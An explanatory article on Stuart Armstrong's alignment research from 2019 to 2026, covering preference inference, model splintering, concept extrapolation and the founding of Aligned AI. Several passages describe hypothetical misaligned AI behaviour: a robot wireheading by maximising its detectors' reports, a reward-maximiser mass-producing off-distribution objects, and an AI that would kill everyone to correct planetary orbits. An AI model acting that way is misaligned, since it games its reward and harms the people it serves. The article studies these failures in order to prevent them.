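# Model splintering and concept extrapolation: Stuart Armstrong's alignment agenda from 2019 to 2026

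## The earlier agenda: building a utility function from human preferences (2018–2020)

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that most alignment problems arise because people define an AI's goals using concepts that break down when the AI's picture of the world changes. He called this breakdown model splintering. His remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concepts into the new picture. In February 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on it.

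The idea came out of an earlier project in which Armstrong tried to work out how an AI could learn what people want from what they do and say. He had come to AI safety from mathematics, with an Oxford doctorate in geometry. According to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he had also worked with DeepMind on "interruptibility".

Suppose a household robot tidies a child's bedroom. Its world model, meaning its working description of how the world behaves, contains toys, clothes, a floor and a box. It describes the room using features, which are properties such as "soft", "on the floor" and "is a toy". The robot's reward function is a rule that scores situations, here one point for every toy in the box, and so defines what training teaches the robot to bring about. Then the family gets a kitten, which falls asleep among the soft toys. The robot is now out-of-distribution: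 its situation differs in kind from those it trained on, and a small soft thing on the floor may no longer be a toy. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong placed such cases on a continuum that runs from slightly unfamiliar places to changes of ontology, the basic kinds of thing that a world model contains.

A rule that scores everything a person cares about is hard to write down, so many researchers hoped that an AI could infer it from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, usually that they act optimally, or optimally with some random noise. But people also procrastinate, forget and fool themselves in systematic ways, and an AI that assumes a smoker is rational will conclude that the smoker doesn't want to quit.

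### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an AI cannot learn both an agent's goal and its irrationality from the agent's behaviour alone. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, was published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. R scores what the person does in each situation. p turns that reward into behavior, and includes the person's foresight, habits and biases. Applying p to R gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. To give the AI every advantage, they assumed that it already knows the whole policy, so it would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to recover p and R from π.

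For any reward function, there is a planner compatible with the policy π, namely one that ignores its reward and always outputs π. The proof takes one line, and the result alone need not be very worrying, since such a planner looks contrived. A more awkward example involves a hypothetical person, Maria, who drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening, and two possible reward functions for her, R and its negative.

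| Time | Drink | Score under R | Score under −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Morning | Tea | 0 | 0 |
| Evening | Coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Evening | Tea | 1 | −1 |

If Maria is rational and her reward function is R, she picks the option with the higher score each time, which means coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. If she is perfectly anti-rational and her reward function is −R, she picks the option with the lower score each time and makes the same choices. The two descriptions predict the same choice in every situation, because the best option under R is always the worst under −R. But an AI that makes her drinks has to choose between them, because it should bring coffee at breakfast if her reward function is R and tea if it is −R.

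Choosing the wrong reward function can lead to very large regret, which is the reward a policy forgoes compared with the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The AI cannot exclude that reward function, because human behaviour does not rule out any.

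When many solutions fit, the usual way to choose among them is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code also turn the policy into an absurd pair that fits. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere, which describes a person who wants nothing. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which describes a person who never errs. Both pairs are close to the minimum complexity. In Maria's case, changing the sign of both planner and reward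 leaves the behaviour the same and adds next to nothing to the program, so R and −R are about equally simple.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair is the shortest of all. The theorems therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the pair people would recognise as correct is *more* complex than the absurd ones. They pointed out, for instance, that a correct planner would have to encode why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The tie between R and −R does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that Occam's razor cannot single out the correct pair. Adding a penalty for running time did not solve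 the problem either.

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a likely goal or a sensible act, and that someone has to build these into an AI. This is a narrower claim than "AI cannot learn human values". The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, carried a similar suggestion that people probably infer each other's goals by assuming that others plan much as they do. An AI might do the same, but people disagree widely about how the far future should go, so this would still not yield a utility function fit to optimise over the long term.

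In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann tried out one such assumption. Alice, playing poker against Bob, holds a full house that only a very unlikely hand can beat, though Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet her action fits both. Reading Alice's decision procedure would help distinguish them. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the reader must know that the variable labelled "cards" really stands for cards, which is what philosophers call the symbol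 grounding problem.

### From partial preferences to a utility function

Alice's case suggests Armstrong's next step, which was to look inside a person's head for preferences if behaviour doesn't fully determine them. In *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function* (2019), he proposed to start from a person at a given moment and construct one utility function for that person. A utility function does the same job as a reward function, but here it scores whole histories of the world. Armstrong discussed the plan at length on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

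Armstrong proposed building the utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's mental model of some small part of the world, between two situations that differ in only one respect. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he gave the example of someone going to the cinema who would rather take a friend along. The model contains the film and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else in the universe is relevant to it. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong acknowledged that treating these inner judgements as the person's real preferences is itself a normative assumption. The approach avoids the impossibility result because mental models are facts about how a person's brain works, not just about what the person does.

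Nobody has more than a few such models in mind at once, so the AI must ask about the others. But questions can create preferences instead of revealing them, so Armstrong allowed only "one-step hypotheticals", which are short questions that do not lead the person into an unusual frame of mind. To find out what the person's inner symbols refer to, he suggested testing whether an inner variable reliably predicts something in the outside world. If it does, it roughly stands for that thing.

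Then comes generalisation. The AI groups similar partial preferences and stretches each group until it covers every possible situation, so that a reluctance to walk down a certain alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. Armstrong left this step to standard machine learning. The AI next normalises the stretched preferences, putting them on a common scale, and adds them up according to their weights:

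U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U is one generalised preference and each w is its weight. Armstrong expected the sum to resolve most contradictions, since two human wishes are seldom exact opposites and some compromise will usually score well on both. He gave less weight to preferences about extreme situations. For preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself, he suggested something closer to a minimum than a sum, because a sum can stay high while one fragile part of it falls to zero.

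People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous or less biased. These meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them but do not automatically overrule them. For example, a vague wish for consistency need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher's wish that simple principles count for more, and these can change the procedure. Armstrong required an ordering in which each meta-preference refers only to what is below it, so that no preference could increase its own weight.

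Armstrong wanted to combine human preferences into a utility function even though people plainly do not have one. The Alignment Newsletter summarised his reason: an agent that does not maximise a utility function loses value it could have gained, so it will tend to rewrite itself into one that does, and it is better to choose the function in advance. Because "humans are a mess of contradictory preferences", as he told the Future of Life Institute, he aimed for an adequate synthesis that stays close to the person's starting values, not for the one true function. He distrusted methods that let a person reflect until their values become consistent, since the resulting values can be arbitrarily far from the original ones.

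Armstrong later worked through the whole procedure by hand for an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019). The robot sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt into bins, and has a mix of preferences about where each should go. It had no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere, so the default normalisation gave both categories the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt were rated as good, though by common sense they are all bad. A meta-preference that only the bins should matter then removed these values. Meta-preferences should work this way, but Armstrong had written this one himself, and a real person might not have one that corrects the error. He also specified the robot's preferences by hand and assumed that machine learning would get the grouping right, because he had found no existing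 agent transparent enough to use.

Armstrong had specified what partial preferences are and given a default rule for nearly every stage of combining them, but he had no working method for reading mental models out of a brain, grounding their symbols, or handling preferences that refer to themselves. The project did not cover how to merge different people's utility functions. He saw many gaps in implementation and no large conceptual ones, though he added that the founders of AI could have said the same in 1956 about their plan for a summer's work. He thought the approach had at least a 10% chance of being possible.

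### Objections and replies

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Armstrong remarked that people tended to have strong opinions about how to combine preferences, although finding them was more important. Charlie Steiner (2019) addressed how to find them in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He liked the outline better than most proposals but thought it ran against the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, which is that large models with plenty of computing power tend to beat systems that people assemble from parts they understand. His deeper objection was that an AI that learns by predicting human behaviour will drift towards descriptions more detailed than the ones people use, and once it divides up the world differently, it will also extend human values differently. For example, someone who values being "healthy" might happily become a cyborg, but an AI that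 had learned health as a certain state of the organs would refuse. Steiner wanted the AI to match human concepts, but he admitted that nobody could yet say in a principled way what matching them would mean.

A commenter answered Steiner that generalisation is the central problem of all machine learning, and that any AI powerful enough to worry about will have solved it. The commenter suggested that the system could find every reasonable generalisation of what people have told it, construct examples on which these disagree, and ask people about them. Armstrong's company would later work on a related idea. Steiner replied that training data never determine how to generalise beyond them, so the information that picks out "human values" from all the other patterns in human behaviour must come from another source, and that people asked about strange futures may give confident but worthless answers.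 Steiner's argument is the stronger one, for much the same reason that Occam's razor failed.

Another commenter on Steiner's post called preferences too "leaky" an abstraction, arguing that beneath them people have good and bad feelings attached to mental acts. Steiner replied that beneath those feelings there are only atoms, and that any description should be judged by whether it helps an AI behave well.

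Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Steiner's two main criticisms and added that finding a utility function that an AI can safely optimise is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He preferred more tractable approaches to a plan that had to solve "at least 5 major open problems in philosophy". Armstrong had accepted that description. He answered that any AI that comes to shape most of the future will embody some solution to those problems, whether or not anyone wrote it down, and that relying on human judgement in the meantime works only while people still understand the situations they face. Their views were perhaps closer than this suggests, since in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) Shah listed an "adequate utility function" among the reasons for optimism about learning human values, alongside AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want and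 keep updating.

Armstrong conceded more to a reader who said that he valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and did not see how standard machine learning could find out. Armstrong classified this as a problem of symbol grounding rather than generalisation, which did not make it any easier, and he agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

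The choice of a utility function continued to draw criticism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that utility functions don't account for the possibility that some values cannot be measured against each other. Armstrong's weighted sum assumes that all values can be measured this way.

### Concepts that give out

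The reader's puzzle about consciousness was one instance of a general weakness. People form their partial preferences in ordinary circumstances, using ordinary concepts, but a utility function has to score every circumstance. Armstrong's example was a preference for "natural" products, a word that becomes hard to apply once technology can make nearly anything. He proposed using what people associate with the word instead, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", because those ideas still apply in more situations. For stranger cases, such as what to do if plants were conscious, he proposed giving the preference less weight or having the AI avoid the situation. The Alignment Newsletter called the need to extrapolate where moral concepts break down "the biggest challenge to the research agenda".

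The toy robot has the same problem when purple cubes arrive on the belt. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes three ways to extend the robot's goal. The robot could ignore purple objects, which requires a sharp line between a purplish rube and a reddish purple cube. It could count a purple cube as a rube of lower value. Or it could treat its task as sorting by degree and use the two spare bins for the in-between cases. All three agree on red cubes and blue eggs. Armstrong wrote that the right choice depends on how machine learning extrapolates concepts, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's meta-preferences. He had no rule for deciding, and in 2020 finding one became his main subject, with the synthesis of preferences as one case of that problem.

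## Model splintering and its formal definition (2020–2021)

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the moment the heart stopped. The person also stopped responding for good and the brain began to decay, so it hardly mattered which of these the word referred to. It began to matter when surgeons learned to transplant hearts, because a patient could then survive losing their own. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a later introduction to Armstrong's idea, describes a hypothetical police AI that keeps the old definition and arrests transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Today death is usually defined as brain death, which preserves most of what the word used to mean.

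Armstrong described this kind of breakdown, model splintering, in an August 2020 post that opens his sequence *Generalised models* (2020–2021). If a goal depends on the concepts that break down, it becomes ill-defined too, which is value splintering.

Honour is a moral concept that has already splintered. In societies that prized it, honour covered reputation, chastity, integrity, a right to precedence and a readiness to take revenge, and most people would have considered these one thing. Today these qualities are so easily separated that the word has no single meaning. Armstrong asked what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Telling Homer to use modern concepts would not help, because those will splinter too. Armstrong expected this to happen to happiness. Happy people now tend to have friends, health, some freedom and a continuous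 sense of who they are, but a powerful AI could create beings with only some of these. He thought people will have to decide whether such beings are "happy" rather than discover it, though some answers are clearly bad, such as counting statues of happy people.

### From one imperfect model to the next

Armstrong's central claim was that researchers should study the move from one imperfect model to the next, because that is where goals break down. Theorists often start instead with an ideal reasoner and ask how closely a real system can approximate it. One such ideal is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that treats every possible computer program as a theory of the world.

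Armstrong's best argument is that AIXI would not detect when a change in its model of the world might leave its goal meaningless. Suppose its observations stop fitting classical physics and start fitting quantum mechanics. AIXI gives more weight to programs that predict quantum observations, but it reweights programs after every observation, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes this change from a harmless one. One can always describe the change afterwards as ordinary Bayesian updating, but that description needs a feature that nobody had thought of beforehand, and the hard part is deciding what to do about the missing feature.

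Ethics has no ideal to approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover or construct a complete moral system, but nobody has one that a programmer could implement. People do have rules of thumb and some sense of how to extend them reasonably. Armstrong added that an AI may not need a complete system. For example, if supervisors remove most of the odd objects before a sorting robot sees them, the robot only has to handle the few they miss.

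This is convincing for a sorting robot, but less so for an AI that transforms the world. Many small extensions, each reasonable, could add up to a goal that nobody would have accepted at the start. Armstrong's own formalism contains a precise version of this problem.

### Models, refinements and refactorings

Armstrong wanted a definition broad enough for Newtonian mechanics, a neural network's picture of a factory and a person's idea of honour. He defined a model as three things:

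M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q gives the probability Q(E₁ | E₂) that the environment is in the set E₁, given that it is in the set E₂. Q covers forecasts, inferences about the past, and deductions such as working out a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and quantity. In Newtonian mechanics, F includes mass and velocity, and E leaves out speeds and energies at which relativity or quantum effects matter.

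A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covered and is better by some measure, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q links the two by taking new environments back to old ones. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it, but the new model may also contain situations that had no place in the old one. So q applies only to a part of E*, written E*₀. To compare the models, one translates the new probabilities into the old terms:

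Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) means all the new environments that map into E₁. M* is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

The ideal gas laws, for example, treat all gases alike. The van der Waals equations add a feature that differs from gas to gas, the volume occupied by a mole of the molecules themselves. The second model therefore distinguishes a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure, and q maps both to the same "litre of gas" in the first model.

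Now suppose that the old model had a reward function R. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* that uses the new features and agrees with R wherever R applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

This condition does not restrict R* outside E*₀, so two refactorings can agree on everything the old model covered and disagree about everything else.

### Bleggs and rubes

The sorting robot shows how this happens. Its training set contains 10 rubes, which are smooth red cubes, and 10 bleggs, which are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark. The supervisor thinks only about colour and rewards the robot according to the number of red objects. The robot also notices shape, texture and glow. It then encounters a furred red cube that does not glow.

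| Reward function | Training set | With the furred red cube |
|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 10 | 11 |
| Count smooth objects | 10 | 10 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ non-glowing − red | 10 | 10.5 |

All three are refactorings of the supervisor's reward. So is any other weighted sum of the four counts whose weights add up to 1.

The reward splinters when features that used to occur together no longer do. The last rule in the table gives redness a negative weight, but this does no harm while the features still occur together. If the robot can see only that an object is red, Q implies that it is also a smooth cube that does not glow, so its expected score is 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, the same as for any rube. Learning a new feature doesn't necessarily splinter the reward either. If the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and only rubes have either colour, it can count both.

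It would be too strict to say that a refinement splinters a reward whenever two refactorings disagree about some possible environment. Suppose the twenty-first object is an ordinary rube. "Count red objects" gives 11, while "count red objects except the twenty-first" gives 10, and both match the training set. By this standard, any change in the world would splinter every reward. Philosophers know the puzzle from "grue", an invented colour word that means green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

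Armstrong's answer was to consider only natural refactorings. R* is natural if it approximately matches the old reward wherever that applied (R* ≈ R∘q) and has a simple definition in terms of simple features. A refinement splinters R if some natural refactorings disagree by more than a tolerable amount. In a technical companion post, he said instead that R splinters when it has no *unique* natural refactoring, which also covers concepts with no successor at all. He later gave a likely example on AXRP, saying that air and fire, as the ancient Greeks understood them, have no real counterpart in modern physics.

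The definition relies heavily on the words "simply" and "approximately", which Armstrong admitted were "weaselly terms". What counts as simple depends on the language, as it did when Occam's razor failed to pick out a person's real goal. For example, replacing the feature "temperature" with "divergence from standard temperatures" changes which rules are easy to state.

The tolerance for disagreement is just as hard to set. Armstrong's example has a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one odd object, so "count red" and "count smooth" differ by about one part in a billion, which any ordinary tolerance would ignore. But if furred red cubes take fewer resources to make than rubes, an AI that maximises the number of red objects will make as many of them as it can, and the difference will no longer be small. The tolerance therefore has to depend on what the AI could bring about as well as on how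 common odd objects are now.

In 2022 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the grue problem with the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. One extrapolation keeps this preference forever, and another reverses it once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two are exact opposites, so no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that people ignore such reversals in science and can ignore them here too unless there is evidence for one, since a real wish to switch should show in what the person says and does. This rule is sensible, but it relies on human judgement about which changes are relevant, and the formalism does not supply that judgement. The simplest extension is also not always right. A commenter on the 2020 post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave these two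 alone, although "sort every rube except that one" looks just like the rules Armstrong wanted to exclude.

The formalism also shows how a series of steps can go wrong even when each seems harmless. Suppose colour and shape always match in training but vary independently in the wider world. A robot that knows only about colour enters the wider world and keeps counting red objects. When it later learns about shape, it naturally continues to count red objects. Neither step looks ambiguous, but if the robot compares its final model with the training set, it finds that the reward could equally have been for cubes. Armstrong concluded that an AI should look for splintering from its model of the training environment, not from its latest extension. This qualifies his central claim, since an AI that studied only each move from one model to the next would miss the ambiguity.

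### What detecting splintering might be good for

Armstrong then connected the idea to most of AI safety. In the slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, he restated ten standard problems in terms of splintering. For instance, he described Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it, as the splintering of the assumption that the measure equals the desired behaviour. He warned in the 2020 post that "cure-alls cure nothing", and restating a problem does not solve it, but several of the restatements suggest something for an AI to check.

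One is whether it has gone out-of-distribution. Suppose all the rubes in training contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium, but neither the robot nor its supervisor knew this. Later the robot learns about metals and finds many rubes in the wider world that contain vanadium. Its reward now has several natural refactorings, one of which counts palladium. So the robot can tell that it is out-of-distribution, even on a feature that nobody had noticed during training.

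An AI could also use splintering to judge when to be cautious. Some proposed designs limit how hard an AI optimises; a quantilizer, for example, chooses at random among its better actions instead of always taking the best. But Armstrong saw no good way to decide how strong the limit should be. He proposed that an AI become more conservative as its reward splinters further, and that it save its requests for human feedback, which is slow and expensive, for when this happens.

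This is close to inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the one the designer wants. It considers every reward function that could have produced the same signals in training, and maximises the lowest score that any of them gives. In the factory, that would remove the incentive to make furred red cubes. Making another one raises the count of red objects but not of smooth ones, whereas making an ordinary rube raises both. Armstrong said the two approaches were almost the same, except that he assumed a true reward defined on uncertain features instead of an unknown reward. The difference matters most when a feature appears that was not in the original model. Inverse reward design starts from a full space of possible rewards, while a test for splintering can run again whenever the features change.

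Wireheading is when an AI takes control of its reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Armstrong imagined a robot with ten features, five describing objects and five describing what its detectors report about those objects. In training the two sets always match, so the robot might learn to maximise the reports. Once it models situations where they differ, the reward splinters, and the robot can ask which set people meant. But an AI that has already settled on maximising the reports has no reason to ask, so the method works only if designers build the AI to keep its goal open to revision and check for alternatives.

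A similar comparison could test whether people have understood an AI. Suppose researchers think that a classifier recognises pandas by their white bodies and black arms. They give it examples of that pattern to confirm that the pattern and its "panda" category coincide on the training data, rather than to train it. If the two later diverge, the AI reports that the interpretation has failed.

This leaves open what the AI should do when several refactorings remain and nobody can answer its questions. Armstrong returned to his 2019 agenda, which he now presented as one way to choose among refactorings or combine them. In these terms, extending a partial preference to every situation means refactoring it, and the weights and meta-preferences determine how to combine the results. He took this as a sign that automating the choice might not be impossible. But in 2019 he had left the extension to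 standard machine learning, and he now identified that step as the central problem. A follow-up post, *Reward splintering for AI design*, suggests that an AI should check with people at first, then use a conservative mix of the possible extrapolations once people can no longer guide it.

### Keeping what training took for granted

Training data leave out whatever never varies. If every example shows a human, happy or sad, nothing in the reward tells an AI not to replace humans with cheerful robots. Armstrong's proposed remedy was a "feature-preserving" reward that favours situations typical of the training environment. Typicality is log Q, which is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as a situation becomes less probable. His formula multiplies it by the distance between the reward R and its highest value in training:

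(max R − R) · log Q

A numerical example shows a flaw in the formula. The example uses natural logarithms and a maximum reward of 10, and compares an ordinary scene of contented people with a very unusual one full of smiling robots.

| Scene | R | Q | (10 − R) · log Q | R + log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented people | 9 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Smiling robots | 10 | 0.000001 | 0 | −3.8 |

When R is at most 10, the product is at most zero, and it equals zero whenever R is 10, however strange the situation, so the robots win. If the AI finds a way to score above 10, the first factor becomes negative and the formula rewards strangeness. Adding the terms instead, as in R + α·log Q with α positive, penalises the robots, but in this example the people win only if α is above about 0.09.

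Armstrong worried instead that the formula was too restrictive. For example, if the date is a feature, everything that happens after training is untypical. He suggested adding robots to the training set as negative examples and naming features that may safely vary, though someone has to choose those features. Elsewhere in the post, he noted that if an AI learns to drive from recorded taxi journeys in which every passenger survived and every car was yellow, it has no reason to care more about the passengers' survival than about the car's color.

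### Responses

Rohin Shah, who had been sceptical of the 2019 agenda, was more favourable to model splintering, though he endorsed the choice of problem more than any result. In *AN 115 AI safety research problems in the AI GA framework*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he called generalisation and ambiguity outside the training distribution "extremely important and fundamental to AI alignment". He thought splintering could be a fruitful approach for people who wanted to study them more formally.

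Koen Holtman, another researcher, objected in the comments that Armstrong had conflated going out-of-distribution with model splintering. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs, for example, may learn to tell them apart by colour. If it is then shown a white cat, it is out-of-distribution, but it has not refined its model, since its features and probabilities are the same as before. Holtman regarded leaving the distribution as something that happens to a system, whereas splintering is a change the system makes to itself. He added that in most machine-learning systems the set of features never changes.

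Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one might also work for the other. Holtman answered that it affects prevention. Engineers might address the first problem by controlling the environment or detecting when it changes, but they would address the second by changing how the system learns. Holtman agreed that the remedies might be much the same once things had gone wrong, and Armstrong said he was most interested in remedies the AI could apply itself.

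Armstrong's definitions do cover the white cat, because a model can be refined by enlarging E, the range of situations in which the model is valid, while F stays the same. But an ordinary classifier has no representation of E, so it cannot detect that E has grown. Holtman's distinction therefore matters for building a detector. He also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree, and only one part of automating how an AI handles these situations.

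### The category-theory version

In *Generalised models as a category* (2021), Armstrong rebuilt the formalism using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them, called morphisms. The objects are his models. A morphism is a relation r that links environments in one model to compatible environments in another, subject to two conditions on every set of environments A in the first model and B in the second:

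Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B))

Armstrong pictured probability flowing along the links. Suppose the old model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a tank containing gas and 0.4 to it being empty. The new model assigns 0.4 to nitrogen, 0.2 to oxygen and 0.4 to empty. If r links "gas" to both "nitrogen" and "oxygen", and "empty" to "empty", both conditions hold.

Suppose someone then looks inside and finds that the tank is not empty. Armstrong listed this kind of update among his examples of morphisms, and represented it by deleting the excluded environments. But "empty" had a probability of 0.4 and now links to no environment in the new model, so the first condition would require 0.4 ≤ 0. Taken literally, the definition does not count simply learning a fact as a morphism. Armstrong later studied looser "imperfect morphisms", and acknowledged in his slides that the category version did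 not integrate features well or account for improvements to Q.

A category theorist who tried to use the framework reached a similar verdict in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022). None of the proposed morphisms captured the important updates, and there was little category theory to apply until someone found morphisms that did. One problem is that r records only whether two environments are compatible, while Q allows for degrees. The post suggests replacing r with a joint probability distribution over both models' features, from which one could recover each model's own probabilities. With suitable morphisms, mathematicians might prove that a procedure for updating an AI's model is safe, or that no safe procedure exists.

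By then Armstrong himself did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. He told AXRP that he had built it to make sure that it could express any change of ontology, but that universality of this kind is "cheap and easy" in mathematics. He could easily construct toy worlds in which concepts extend well and others in which they fail, but the formalism could not show which case human values resemble. He now regarded the question of how far human values can safely extend as more experimental than theoretical.

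## The founding of Aligned AI and the dispute over its central claim (2022)

By early 2022, Armstrong thought model splintering was important enough to build a company around. He and Rebecca Gorman, who had been doing safety research with him, founded Aligned AI in Oxford and announced it on 17 February. *Aligned AI*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes the company as a benefit corporation, a for-profit business that commits itself to a public purpose. Its purpose was to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

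The founders wanted alignment methods used throughout the world's software before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They planned to start by selling alignment for more limited systems, arguing that companies would already value an algorithm that doesn't misbehave as soon as it meets something new, and that acts cautiously and asks for guidance when its goal becomes ambiguous.

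A reader asked why Aligned AI was a company and not a charity. Gorman answered that she used to ask Armstrong how their research would get into the AIs that people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar labs would build it in, and she would reply, "But what about everybody else?" Aligned AI was meant to supply those other developers. She also hoped to recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate their earnings. She didn't think sales would depend on regulation. She compared the future product to the design software that engineers buy because they want their bridges to stay up, and thought companies would similarly want to avoid the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow when an AI goes wrong.

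The company had no such product yet. When one reader asked which AIs it could align now and what it would charge to align a language model with 20 billion parameters, Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman. Others advised the founders to bundle alignment with services that companies already bought, such as checks for bias and privacy, and the founders welcomed the suggestion. More worryingly, one commenter said that the demands of immediate deployment might distract the founders from problems specific to AGI.

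### Four terms

Armstrong had used "model splintering" and "value extrapolation" loosely for several related ideas. In a post with Gorman, he separated these ideas into two kinds of breakdown and a remedy for each.

| | Any feature or concept | A goal, preference or reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown when the world model changes | Model splintering | Value splintering |
| Extension to the new world model | Concept extrapolation | Value extrapolation |

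The distinction matters for AI that is supposed to have a low impact on the world. Turner and colleagues had proposed "attainable utility preservation", which penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. In typical situations, an AI that respects the penalty also gains little power and causes few side effects. In more general situations, it can respect the penalty and still gain power and cause large side effects. The formula is as precise as before, but it no longer captures what people meant by "power" and "side effects". Since limiting power and side effects is not the AI's goal, the remedy is concept extrapolation. Armstrong and Gorman concluded that solving concept extrapolation would help many approaches to AI safety, including those that never try to learn human values.

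They conceded that one could equally say the concepts stay the same and only the correlation between them fails, because most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features. This invites a commenter's objection to the post. Machine-learning researchers already use the term "underspecification" when a training process could have produced many different predictors that perform about equally well, and the commenter asked what splintering added besides the context of alignment.

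For an ordinary classifier, whose features never change, Armstrong's term adds little to "underspecification", which describes what the training data leave undecided. But Armstrong also asked what an AI should do when it later acquires new features and can describe differences that nobody could have stated during training. That question deserves its own name, although much of the early experimental work concerned classifiers with fixed features.

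### Is value extrapolation necessary?

In March 2022, Armstrong listed the beliefs behind the company in a question-and-answer session, *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*. The boldest was that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

He had defended the first half in an earlier post, against researchers who hoped to make a powerful AI safe in general and give it human values afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had suggested a test for such an AI: put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Armstrong replied that a superintelligent AI cannot avoid affecting the world, and that whether an effect counts as large or dangerous depends on human values. In his example, the AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits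 within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace far less mass than that shift, so an AI without human values might accept killing everyone in order to correct the orbits. If the AI builds nanobots to copy the strawberry, it must also decide whether people may use them afterwards, and which people.

Rohin Shah agreed that a safe AI needs some information about human values but thought this a very weak conclusion, since even GPT-3 had plenty of it. He did not think it followed that designers must build in all of human values, down to the exotic philosophical cases. An AI could explain the options and ask, as a well-motivated human assistant does. Armstrong offered a harder case, in which the AI's actions will determine which of two new AGI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unprecedented situation. Shah still thought the AI should ask. If the person's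 reply depends on the order of the questions, he thought the AI should ask how they would like to be asked, and if that fails too, it could choose at random or take an average.

Another commenter proposed an AI that does nothing unless a plan looks clearly acceptable. It could learn what people regard as uncontroversial by watching many videos, and its designers would then only have to make it want to stay within those limits. Armstrong thought that such an AI would need to know so much about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned. But an AI can know human norms without being motivated to follow them, and the commenter had argued that more complicated norms are harder to learn but don't make it harder to give an AI that motivation.

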